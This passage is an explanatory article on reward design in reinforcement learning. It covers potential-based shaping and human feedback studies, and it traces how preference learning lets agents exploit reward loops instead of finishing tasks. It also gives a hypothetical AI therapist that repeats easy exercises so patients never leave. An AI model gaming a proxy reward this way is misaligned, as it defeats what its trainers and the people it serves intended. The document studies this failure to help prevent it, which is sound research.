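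On the ladder, let the top rung have a potential of 1 and every other place a potential of 0. Climbing onto the top rung earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and stepping down earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. The step down comes one step later, so the agent discounts it once:

$$0.99 + 0.99 \times (-1) = 0$$

Going up and down therefore earns nothing, however often the explorer does it and however large the potential. A trainer who uses potentials can give the top rung a score of 1,000 without making the loop better than the key, whereas a one-way bonus of 0.166 was already too large.

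The converse of the theorem also holds. *Robusta* (2021) states that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is optimal under the original one. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential-based bonuses are still the only safe additions when the trainer cares about a much smaller set of environments. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task. For example, a one-way bonus of 0.1 on the ladder leaves the key as the best choice. But the trainer has no guarantee of this and has to check the numbers for her own environment.

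### Where the guarantee stops

*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) notes that the ideal potential is each state's value under an optimal policy. A trainer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice she uses an estimate, such as the distance to the goal. A poor estimate doesn't change which policy is best, but it can slow learning. *PhysEDA* (2026) notes that a potential unrelated to the true return only adds noise.

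Rewards learned from people rarely have the form the theorem requires. The theorem compares the original reward with the original reward plus a bonus, but in the Atari experiments the reward model's predictions made up the whole reward. Bahrpeyma classes this as replacing the reward, and points out that the guarantee does not carry over without a separate proof linking the replacement to the original task. Training a reward model on preference labels does not force it to subtract as much reward when the agent undoes a step as it gave when the agent took it. The same applies to rewards that language models write as code, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* acknowledges of its own rewards.

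According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting arbitrary rewards into potential-based ones, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this method can change the optimal policy.

Even a correct potential guarantees nothing about how the agent behaves while learning. In the grid experiments, Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a potential that rose with straight-line distance from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Because the potential of every final state has to be zero, stepping into lava halfway to the goal earned a bonus of 0.5, while the best possible step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, death and success earn the same total bonus, so lava is never the best choice, but an untrained agent learns first from what it receives at each step. With the wider view,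 53% of its episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 23% for agents that had only the reward for reaching the goal.

### Loop neutrality

Theoretical work on tool-using agents derives a similar rule from the loops themselves. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer a question about a series of images, using tools to read or measure what they contain and saving notes before it answers. A program splits each task into subgoals and checks which ones the agent has met with valid evidence. The progress score is the share of subgoals met, from 0 to 1.

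They call a reward based on this score *loop-neutral* if the agent earns nothing in total whenever its progress returns to where it began. Let *F*(*x*, *y*) be the reward when progress moves from *x* to *y*. They prove that *F* is loop-neutral if and only if there is a function *h* such that

$$F(x, y) = h(y) - h(x)$$

If the reward has this form, the terms cancel around any loop. For the other direction, define *h*(*x*) as the reward for going from 0 to *x*. Going from 0 to *x* and back must earn nothing, so the way back earns −*h*(*x*). Going from 0 to *x*, then to *y*, then back to 0 must also earn nothing, so

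$$h(x) + F(x, y) - h(y) = 0$$

and *F*(*x*, *y*) has to equal *h*(*y*) − *h*(*x*). A trainer who wants loops of progress to earn exactly nothing has no other option.

Their rule contains no discount factor, because it adds up rewards at full size. If an agent discounts future rewards, a reward equal to the plain difference in scores can add up to zero around every loop and still keep the agent from the goal. Suppose the top rung has a score of 10, every other place has 0, and the trainer uses the plain difference as the reward. Standing on the rung earns 0. Leaving it brings an immediate penalty of 10, and the key adds only 8.18, so the explorer does best to stay. The 1999 formula avoids this by giving a penalty of 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1 for each step spent on the rung. If he stays forever, these penalties add up to 10, the same as the penalty for leaving, so he gains nothing by staying.

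Chen and colleagues compared this kind of reward with a *cumulative* reward, which gives the agent its current progress score again at every step. Suppose a task has ten equal subgoals, the last of which is the answer, and lasts 20 steps. An agent that meets the first nine at once and never answers receives 0.9 × 20 = 18. An agent that progresses steadily and answers at the last step receives only 10.5, even though it finishes the task. Finishing can still increase the total if rewards continue after the answer. In that case, an agent that met nine subgoals at the first step and answered at the second would receive 19.9.

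The researchers trained copies of the same small model with different rewards and tested them on the same 500 tasks. A task counted as complete only if the agent met every subgoal, including the answer.

| Reward for progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% |
| None | 23.8% |
| Progress paid again at every step | 22.6% |

Rewarding the agent for the change in its progress led it to finish 3.2 percentage points more tasks than rewarding it for its total progress at every step. This was a difference of 16 tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.6 points. On a separate set of 200 tasks, the completion rates were 15.5% and 12.0%. Rewarding total progress did no better than giving no reward for progress, but the agent still finished some tasks. The agent was a visual tool-using model that had already learned from worked examples, so the size of the effect may be quite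 different in a game.

### Telling a trap from a failure to explore

When an agent's proxy reward rises but its score stays flat, the agent may be in a reward trap, or it may not yet have learned that finishing the task earns more reward. To tell which, one has to work out the best policy under the reward as written. If that policy also repeats the side behaviour instead of finishing the task, the reward is at fault; otherwise, the agent has not learned enough.

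On the ladder, a bonus of 0.2 makes the loop worth 9.85, more than the key's 8.18. A bonus of 0.1 makes it worth only 4.93. An explorer might go up and down in exactly the same way with either bonus, but he is in a trap only with the larger one.

Jueng (2026) built a classroom exercise around this test in *Q-Learning Lab*. An agent starts in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid. The goal, eight steps away in the opposite corner, gives a reward of 10. Each step before it carries a penalty of 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Two pits normally carry a penalty of 10 and end the episode. When students change that penalty to a reward of 5 and retrain the agent, it walks into a pit in all ten training runs.

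On a grid this small, a computer can calculate the best policy exactly, and here that policy still goes to the goal. The agent is therefore not exploiting a bad reward, although it looks that way and Jueng admits to having first thought so. From the starting position, the goal is worth 6.38 and the nearest pit only about 4.0. The agent goes to the pit because it is four steps away and ends the episode before the agent can find the goal. The pit becomes the better choice only when its reward exceeds 7.774. With a reward of 20, the best policy and the trained agent both go to the pit, so the reward is at fault. Neither case involves a loop, because the pits end the episode, but comparing the agent with the best policy works the same way for loops.

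The test also shows that a puzzling failure in the grid experiments was a learning problem rather than a reward trap. Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave some agents a potential based on the shortest route around the wall, together with a narrower view of the grid. Three of the ten runs got stuck in loops and never learned the task, although none of the ten runs without shaping failed. In the stuck runs, episodes that ran out of time earned more undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal. This resembles a trap, but reaching the goal was still the best policy, because the agents maximise discounted reward, to which the theorem applies almost exactly. The researchers suspected that the cause was the small reward agents received at each step for being far from the goal, so they shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains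 unknown.

Nobody can calculate the best policy for a whole Atari game, but one can partly check for a trap by taking a recording of someone finishing the task and adding up the proxy reward it would have earned. If the total is higher than what the loop earns, finishing is the better choice under the reward as written, and the agent is not in a trap. If the total is lower, the result is less certain, because a faster way of finishing might still earn more than the loop.

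### What an agent loses without intermediate reward

A trainer could avoid all these loops by rewarding only the finished task, but A3C was trained in much that way on Montezuma's Revenge and never scored. In a review of reward design, Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024) list both rare rewards and rewards that agents exploit as common pitfalls.

The grid experiments show how much good shaping can help. On the version with lava and the wider view, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal succeeded in 76% of the final test episodes. Most of their failures were timeouts, and in 88% of those the agent had never got past the line of lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that a potential based on the shortest safe route raised the success rate to 93%, and the agents learned faster. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, lowered the rate from 76% to 61%. On the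 version with a wall instead of lava, agents with the same view learned well without shaping, and neither potential made much difference.

Some trainers give up the 1999 guarantee on purpose. *Tev* (2026) describes a training method for long tasks that the agent cannot yet complete. If only completion is rewarded, all failed attempts get the same score, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. A common solution is to make the task easier or postpone it until some attempt succeeds. The method in *Tev* keeps the task the same and rewards partial progress, with the scores arranged so that any successful attempt outscores any failed one.

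Over a whole attempt, potential-based shaping cancels the reward for going up and down the ladder, and by the same arithmetic it cancels the reward for getting most of the way to the key and then dying. An algorithm that learns from each step can still use the bonuses along the way, but one that compares only the discounted totals of whole attempts from the same start can't distinguish the near miss from an attempt that made no progress.

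## What people mean when they reward an agent

A trainer could remove the loop on the ladder by taking back the reward for climbing each time the explorer steps down. In experiments, people rarely do this. A reinforcement learning algorithm treats feedback as a quantity to accumulate, but a person who presses a button marked "good" often means "that was right" or "go there next". A trainer who rewards the climb can mean either without wanting the explorer to climb again.

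### Guidance and encouragement

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, examined whether the rewards people give fit the assumptions of a standard learning algorithm. People without training in the subject taught a simulated robot a new task by controlling its reward signal as it acted. They used the signal both to comment on what the robot had done and to guide its next actions. They gave more positive feedback than negative, possibly to motivate the robot, and changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how it learned.

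A standard algorithm credits a reward to past actions, even when the trainer meant it to guide future ones. Suppose the explorer stands at the foot of the ladder and the trainer presses "good" to mean "yes, up there". The algorithm records that standing still earned a reward. An agent that took the signal as she meant it would climb, but on the top rung it would need another signal from her.

The positive bias is easier to measure. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, cite Thomaz and Breazeal's figures from a simulated cooking task. In the first quarter of training, when the agents generally performed worst, 16 of 18 people gave more positive rewards than negative. Over all of training, 69.8% of rewards were positive. Knox and Stone then checked records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these,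 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines in a game, yet their trainers gave them more positive reward than negative.

When a trainer gives general encouragement, an agent that adds up rewards gains by staying in training, whatever it does there. Knox and Stone calculate that staying in a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 50 when the discount factor is 0.99. If the trainer gives a few points for reaching the goal, and feedback stops when the episode ends, the agent gets more reward by staying in the loop than by finishing.

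### Right and wrong steps

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task to find out what kind of learner people have in mind when they give feedback. The learner could be a reward maximiser, which tries to collect as much reward as it can, or it could treat each reward or punishment as a message about whether an action was correct. If the lesson is a single action, such as pressing a lever, both learners respond to a treat by repeating it. To tell them apart, the researchers needed a task with several steps and a way back to the start.

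The task takes place on a three-by-three grid. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left and should follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house at the top right. The other four tiles are a garden, which the dog should stay out of. After each step, a person chooses feedback on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1).

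Consider a teacher who praises every step along the path towards the house and every step out of the garden, gives treats when the dog enters the house from the path, and scolds it for everything else. The learner that treats feedback as messages can work out the route from this. It considers many policies that the teacher might want, and gives more weight to those that would explain her feedback:

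$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here π\* is one such policy, *h* is the record of training so far, and $f_i$ is the feedback for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. Repeated praise for a step makes the learner more certain that the step is right, but gives it no reason to go back and repeat it.

A reward maximiser responds differently to the same teacher. When the dog stands beside the house, it can go in for a reward of 1, which ends the episode. It can also step down into the garden, left onto the path, up and then right, which returns it to the same tile. This loop earns one scolding and three praises. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating it forever is worth

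$$\frac{-0.5 + 0.5\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3)}{1 - 0.9^4} \approx 2.1$$

The dog therefore does better to stay outside. To change this, the teacher has to praise the intermediate steps less or punish the detour more. She can't offer more for the house, because treats are already at the top of the scale.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe these experiments more fully and add several more. In the first, 39 people saw 24 different dogs each take one step, covering every possible step once. The researchers wanted to count only positive cycles that the person would recognise as rewarding. A loop along the path counted only if both steps earned a reward, and a loop through the garden counted only if the person had separately said that a dog would prefer such a mixture of rewards and punishments to nothing.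 By this measure, 36 of the 39 people had created at least one positive cycle. Calculating the best policy with a discount factor of 0.99 raised the number to 38.

The feedback fell into two main patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so they had not simply misunderstood it. Their feedback lets a reward maximiser earn rewards in both directions by walking back and forth along the path, which yields even more reward than going up and down the ladder. In the 2015 analysis by Ho and colleagues, only one person gave feedback suited to a reward maximiser.

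People might have used praise as a message and treats as an incentive, which would make the mixed scale misleading. Ho and colleagues therefore gave 40 people a scale with only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 a scale with only scolding and praise. In the first group, 36 people created positive cycles, and in the second, 35 did.

A teacher might also reward early steps generously and withdraw the rewards once the dog has learned. To test this, the researchers had 37 people train a single dog whose improvement was scripted. On the last day, after two perfect days, the dog walked a six-step loop through the garden and still earned 0.67 on average. When another 41 people saw seven perfect days first, the average fell to 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their rewards for correct intermediate steps had also fallen, but still averaged about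 0.43. Given enough time, people do reduce their rewards, and some loops no longer earn a net reward. This is little help with a reward maximiser, which may never perform perfectly for seven days.

The last three experiments used learners that responded to the feedback. In each, 180 people trained a virtual dog or child for ten days of at most ten steps. Four of the six types of learner maximised reward, and two inferred which actions were correct. A simulated teacher that punished backward steps and rewarded only reaching the goal could teach all six. The human teachers got every type to stay on the path, but only the learners that inferred correct actions reached the goal reliably. The reward maximisers tended to collect rewards on the path instead.

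People did not reduce their praise more for the reward maximisers than for the other learners, although the researchers had told them that a bonus depended on how well their pupil performed alone. The learners that were best at maximising reward were generally the hardest to teach. The study used virtual pupils on one small map, so it doesn't show how people would train an agent after weeks of practice, but ten sessions of watching the agent fail did not make most people change their method.

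On the ladder, a learner that treated feedback as messages would conclude that climbing is correct on the lower rungs. It would not know what to do at the top until the trainer approved of something there, and it might step down and climb again in the meantime. But her praise for the climb would not keep it on the ladder. Once she approved of a step towards the key, the learner could continue, and that approval would not have to outweigh all the praise available on the ladder.

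### Discounting and the end of the episode

Knox and Stone tried to make human feedback work as reward by changing the agent's objective. They started with models of the feedback that 19 people had given while training a short-sighted agent to drive a car up a hill. They then trained new agents on these fixed models with different discount factors. Agents ended with the worst possible performance on all 19 models with a discount factor of 1, and on 18 of them with 0.99. The agents earned more predicted human reward as they got worse at the task. Knox and Stone inspected five of the agents trained with a discount factor of 1, and all five were going round in circles.

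Those 19 people had been watching a short-sighted agent and might have given different feedback to one that looked further ahead. The researchers therefore recruited people online to train a simulated robot to reach water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route takes 19 steps. The agent learned to predict each person's feedback and planned with one of five discount factors between 0 and 1. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

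In the results from 42 people, the agents' performance clearly declined as the discount factor rose. Agents with a discount factor of 0 reached the water five times far more often than agents with a discount factor of 1 (p = 0.0006). At the end of training, 35 of the 42 models of human feedback contained a positive cycle, including half of those from people who gave more punishment than reward. At every discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any of the agents that did.

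Most people whose agents had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward, and at least one trainer described turning to punishment because reward had little effect. This need not contradict Ho and colleagues' finding that people didn't adapt, because the two studies measured different things. Ho and colleagues compared the rewards people gave for the same correct steps, while a ratio of reward to punishment also changes when an agent makes more mistakes. A trainer may give more punishment to an agent that goes round in circles while still rewarding its correct steps as generously as before.

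The end of the episode is part of the problem, because it cuts off mostly positive feedback. Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with 107 people, but this time the robot returned to the start when it reached the water, and its calculations treated the return as an ordinary step in a task that never ends. Agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now did about equally well, and the rate of full success was highest at 0.99.

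The change works because general encouragement no longer discourages the agent from finishing. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change which policy is best, because the agent receives that amount whatever it does. But praise for one particular behaviour can still be a trap, and a large enough reward for each climb would keep the explorer on the ladder even if play continues after the key.

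The maze was also small enough for the computer to update its estimate for every cell about 40 times between actions. In a large task, an agent has to concentrate on the states near its current position. When the researchers tested an agent that did this, it performed much worse, even though its task never ended. They suspect that the positive bias was again the cause. The trainer's praise raises the values of places the agent has visited, while unvisited places stay at zero, so the agent keeps returning to places it knows. It may then never reach the part of the maze where the trainer would have praised it for approaching the goal.

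A trainer could instead do the opposite and punish everything, which gives the agent a reason to end the episode. Knox and Stone point out that this works only if reaching the goal is the only way to end it. In another version of their maze, a pit that also ended the episode was closer to the start than the goal was, so an agent that was only punished would do best by heading for the pit.

### What TAMER gives up

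TAMER, Knox and Stone's system for predicting a trainer's feedback, avoids positive cycles by not looking ahead. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, as if its discount factor were 0. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER divides each feedback signal among the agent's most recent actions.

A discount factor of 0 would not work with the reward from the ladder example, because a key 20 steps away would have no effect on the agent's choices. It can work with human feedback because the person giving the feedback looks ahead. She approves of a step because of where it leads, so an agent that follows her approval at each step can reach a goal that its own calculations don't include.

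On the top rung, a TAMER agent would compare only the feedback it predicts for its next action. It would not step down to earn praise for another climb, because that praise comes one step later. If the trainer had approved of moving towards the key, it would do so. If she had given no feedback on any action there, its predictions would all be about equal, and it might step down by chance and then climb again. If she had praised it only for standing on the top rung, it would stay. A TAMER agent therefore escapes the ladder only if the trainer also gives feedback on the actions that lead away from it.

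Knox and Stone describe this as forcing the trainer to micromanage the agent. The trainer's feedback can convey which action to take, but not the purpose of the actions. They tested the effect in the version of the maze task that never ended, using agents that had already learned to reach the water. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way. One agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and one with a factor of 1 also succeeded, but none below 0.9 did. In a second test, they started the robot in each of ten cells off the usual route. Of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. Some of this advantage may have come from wider experience of the maze during training.

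Many earlier systems had also made the agent short-sighted, though less completely. Thomaz and Breazeal used a discount factor of 0.75. Isbell and colleagues used 0.7 for Cobot, a program that learned from people in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Knox and Stone note that researchers who write the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning for practical applications, but consider learning that looks further ahead more promising for research.

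### Labels on actions

Policy Shaping, which Griffith and colleagues published in 2013, treats each feedback signal as uncertain evidence about the policy the agent should follow, as *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) explains. The method does not predict an amount of reward for the agent to pursue.

A simple case shows the difference. Suppose a trainer labels actions as right or wrong and is correct 80% of the time, and that an action is equally likely to be right or wrong before she says anything. If she has called it right three times and never wrong, the probability that it is right is

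$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 0.98$$

Further approval moves this probability closer to 1 but can't take it past 1. After a thousand presses of "good" for the climb, the agent would put the probability that climbing is correct on that part of the ladder very close to 1. It would have no reason to come down for another press, whereas a reward maximiser would gain from every press.

An agent of this kind still needs labels for what to do at the top. It also depends on the trainer using "good" to mean "correct action", which the 16 people who rewarded almost any step onto the path did not quite do. A trainer like them might approve of every move the explorer made on the ladder, up or down. Both directions would then seem right, and he would have no clear reason to prefer the one that led to the key. Even so, Ho and colleagues report that earlier studies found machines easier to teach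 when they interpreted feedback as signals, and their own learners of this kind coped with the feedback people actually gave.

### Feedback that depends on what the agent already does

TAMER and Policy Shaping both assume that a person judges an action in the same way throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several earlier studies that suggest otherwise, because trainers gave less feedback as learning went on. In one of them, the work on Cobot, this decline caused difficulties. A reward maximiser can only treat the decline as a fall in the reward for what it has learned, but the trainer may simply think the agent no longer needs the feedback. She may also just be tired, so the decline doesn't prove that her judgement depends on what the agent already does.

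For stronger evidence, the researchers asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described for two episodes. In the third, it took the alright dog's detour regardless of its description, so everyone judged the same first step. People gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50.

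| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People approved of a step when it improved on what the dog had done before and disapproved of the same step when it did not. Only the "bad" group differed significantly from the other two.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which measures how much better it is than what the agent usually does:

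$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of the state under the agent's current policy π, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the action value of taking *a* there. (The next section turns to a related measure, which compares an action with the best one available.)

The ladder example shows how this kind of feedback fades. Suppose the explorer is one rung below the top, and at each time step he either climbs or waits. Once at the top, he always goes straight to the key. If he climbs only once in a hundred time steps, climbing has an advantage of about 4.03. If he climbs half the time, the advantage is 0.08, and if he always climbs, it is 0. A trainer who gave feedback this way would praise the first climbs enthusiastically and then stop.

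Such feedback would protect even a reward maximiser, provided it reflected the explorer's habit of going to the key. Stepping down from the top rung would earn −0.163 and climbing back would earn 0, so he would lose reward by going round. People's feedback is less exact. In the experiment with seven perfect days, they still rewarded steps that the dog never got wrong. In the table, the "alright" group's dog was doing what it had always done, so the advantage of its step was about 0, but the group gave it a clearly negative score. They seem to have judged it partly against the route they wanted. The experiment therefore shows that feedback depends on the agent's earlier behaviour, but not that it equals the advantage.

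The researchers built an algorithm on this idea and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It doesn't predict feedback or add it up. After each action, it uses the feedback *f* to adjust the numbers θ that determine the agent's policy:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)$ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Positive feedback therefore makes the agent more likely to repeat the action in that state, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, the agent improves until no small change to its policy would help, though the resulting policy may not be the best possible one.

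In a trial with a wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that combined earlier lessons. It also sometimes forgot what it had learned. In one test, the trainer used a burst of rewards to teach it to stay near the ball, and later gave it a single reward for staying. Because the single reward was smaller than TAMER's prediction, the prediction fell and the robot drove off. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew which kind of feedback suited COACH, so the trial doesn't show how well COACH would work for other people.

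COACH could still leave the explorer stuck on the ladder. In its basic form, praise for a climb affects only the choice to climb, and the trainer can deal separately with what happens at the top. The version on the robot also applied each signal to earlier actions, so that occasional feedback could influence a whole sequence. For ordinary praise, the effect shrank by 5% with each step back. If the explorer steps down and immediately climbs up again, praise for the climb therefore also reinforces the step down, with 95% of the full effect. A trainer who praised every climb and ignored every descent would be teaching him to do both. To get him off the ladder, she would have to stop praising the climb once he had learned it, criticise the descent, or give enough praise for moving towards the key.

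## How learning from preferences turns means into ends

COACH never adds up a trainer's praise, but the Atari experiments turned people's judgements into a reward for the agent to collect. Tracing one label through that system shows how a person's interest in the key can become a reward for standing on the ladder.

### From one label to a reward

Suppose an annotator compares two clips of 25 steps. In one, the explorer reaches the top rung after 20 steps and spends the last five there. In the other, he stands on the floor throughout. The explorer scores no points in either clip. She chooses the climb because it leaves him nearer the key, so she is comparing the values of the clips' final states.

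The standard method cannot represent that reason. It explains every choice by the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside each clip. The reward model therefore has to predict a higher total for the climb, which it can only do by raising the reward for something that appears in the climb and not in the other clip. Suppose the predicted reward is *x* per step on the top rung and 0 everywhere else. If annotators choose the climb 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of 2 between the totals. The five steps on the rung have to account for the whole gap, so *x* is 0.4. An explorer who then stays on the rung for 100 steps collects a reward of 40, although the annotators only wanted him to get there once.

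More labels reduce this reward but don't remove it. Once the agent has started to wait on the rung, the annotator will see clips in which he stands there for all 25 steps. He is still nearer the key than on the floor, so she still prefers the rung 88% of the time, which requires 25*x* = 2. Her earlier preference for the climb over the floor requires 5*x* = 2. If she compares the waiting with the climb, she calls a tie because both clips end in the same place, and that requires 25*x* = 5*x*. No value of *x* satisfies all three equations. If the three comparisons come up equally often, the best fit is an *x* of about 0.048, and 100 steps on the rung still earn 4.8. Labels computed from the game's score would have made all three comparisons ties and brought *x* down to 0.

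The Atari reward model could not have solved this by counting climbs. Its input was four stacked frames, about a quarter of a second of play, and it had no memory of earlier frames. The frames from the explorer's tenth climb up the ladder can be identical to those from his first, and the model then predicts the same reward for both. This follows from the model's design, though Ibarz and colleagues don't make the point. The four frames do show which way the explorer is moving, so the model could have learned to penalize him for climbing down. Whether it would learn this from the labels depends on what people are judging when they choose a clip.

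### Mixing value into reward

Marklund and colleagues describe the problem as confusing two kinds of goal. A *terminal goal* is a state a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one she wants as a means to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it but care about her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

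To make this precise, they judge a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited run, without discounting. The best possible average is $r_*$. The value of a state is then the head start it gives, measured as the expected total of rewards above or below that average under the optimal policy:

$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \uparrow 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(S_t) - r_*\big) \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right]$$

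A proxy reward $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if there are numbers $c > 0$, $k$ and $\beta$, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

The number β is the degree of conflation. If it is close to 0, the proxy is almost the true reward, and if it is 1, the proxy rewards value alone. The constants *c* and *k* are there because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward.

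Their main example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | *M* | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

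In the ladder example, the instrumental goal is to reach the top rung, the terminal goal is to get the key, and the common state is the long journey before the next chance at a key.

Let *M* be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps in the common state on average, then one step at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. Each cycle of 102 steps earns −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, and no policy does better. Suppose the proxy reward is correct except that it gives 1 at the instrumental goal instead of −1. The full cycle earns 21 in proxy reward over 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step, nearly five times as much. An agent trained on the proxy therefore stays there, and its average true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

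The proxy in this example still gives 20 times as much reward for the terminal goal as for the instrumental one. Its degree of conflation is about 0.10. Even a proxy reward of 0.2 at the instrumental goal (β of about 0.06) would be just enough to keep the agent there.

Theorem 1 generalises the example. Take any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If *M* is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average of −1. A rough calculation shows why. Mixing a share β of value into the reward makes the instrumental goal pay about β*M* − 1 more per step than the common state, while the full cycle pays only about ε*M* per step. Staying is therefore better when approximately

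$$\beta > \varepsilon + \frac{1}{M}$$

With *M* at 20 and ε at 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.06. It shrinks towards zero as the terminal goal becomes more valuable and harder to reach again, so any fixed amount of conflation eventually becomes too much. The bounds in the published proof are stricter than necessary. For a β of 0.1, they require *M* to exceed 900, whereas 20 was enough here.

Theorem 2 explains how preference learning can produce such a proxy. Suppose a person judges a clip by the reward it contains plus the value of the state in which it ends, and the labels compare single steps from the same starting state, one leading to *s* and the other to *s′*. The starting state contributes equally to both clips, so her choice depends only on *V*(*s*) − *V*(*s′*). The standard method explains the same choice by $\hat r(s) - \hat r(s')$. With unlimited labels the two differences have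 to match:

$$\hat r(s) - \hat r(s') = V(s) - V(s')$$

If such comparisons link every pair of states, directly or through a chain, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. The agent then trains on the person's expectations as if they were her goals.

Theorem 3 applies this result to the three-state example, for a person whose values are correct. An agent trained on the learned reward stays at the instrumental goal whenever

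$$M > \frac{1 + \varepsilon + \varepsilon^2}{1 - \varepsilon^2}$$

When ε is 0.01, the bound is about 1.01. The cycle is worth making only when *M* is above 1, so the learned reward fails in almost every case where the cycle is worth making. When *M* is 20, the learned reward is 18.6 higher at the instrumental goal than in the common state, and 19.8 higher at the terminal goal. If the common state's learned reward is 0, staying at the instrumental goal earns 18.6 per step, while the full cycle earns about 0.38 per step.

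The Atari labels do not meet the conditions of Theorem 2, because each clip lasted 25 steps and Ibarz and colleagues drew the clips at random, so two clips rarely began in the same state. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value instead of an exact copy of the value. The ladder labels above behave this way, since the best fit still rewards waiting, but much less than the original 0.4.

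### Which environments are vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make a small amount of conflation so harmful:

1. Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
2. Other states offer high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

Both properties are needed. If the agent in the three-state example could leave the common state in one step, a cycle would take three steps and earn 7 per step in proxy reward, so the agent would no longer prefer staying at the instrumental goal, which earns 1 per step. If it could not stay there, it would have to continue to the terminal goal to collect more reward.

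They also imagine an AI therapist that treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment begins by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, and the time gradually increases. A reward function learned from choices between transcripts would probably reward these short exercises. A cured patient leaves and the reward stops, so the therapist could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise and never making it harder.

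Their real example is Montezuma's Revenge, but they get the rules wrong. They write that the explorer needs the key to complete the level, that the game then ends, and that the agent therefore can't return to the goal. But play continues after the explorer takes the key, and the key reappears. Even if the game had ended there, the agent could still have earned the reward again in the 2018 study, because Ibarz and colleagues had removed the boundaries between episodes. When one game ended, the agent went straight into the next, with the key back in place.

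A weaker version of their reading holds up, in which the key only has to be slow to revisit, not impossible. Getting it again does take a long time compared with staying on a rung. The top rung meets the second condition because it earns nothing, while the expert who recorded the demonstrations earned about nine points per agent step. But the theorems are about average reward, and the Atari agents had a discount factor of 0.99, so a second key 500 steps away would count for less than 1% of its reward. Agents that discount this heavily would neglect later keys even if they were plentiful. The earlier comparison between a discounted loop and a discounted key describes these agents better.

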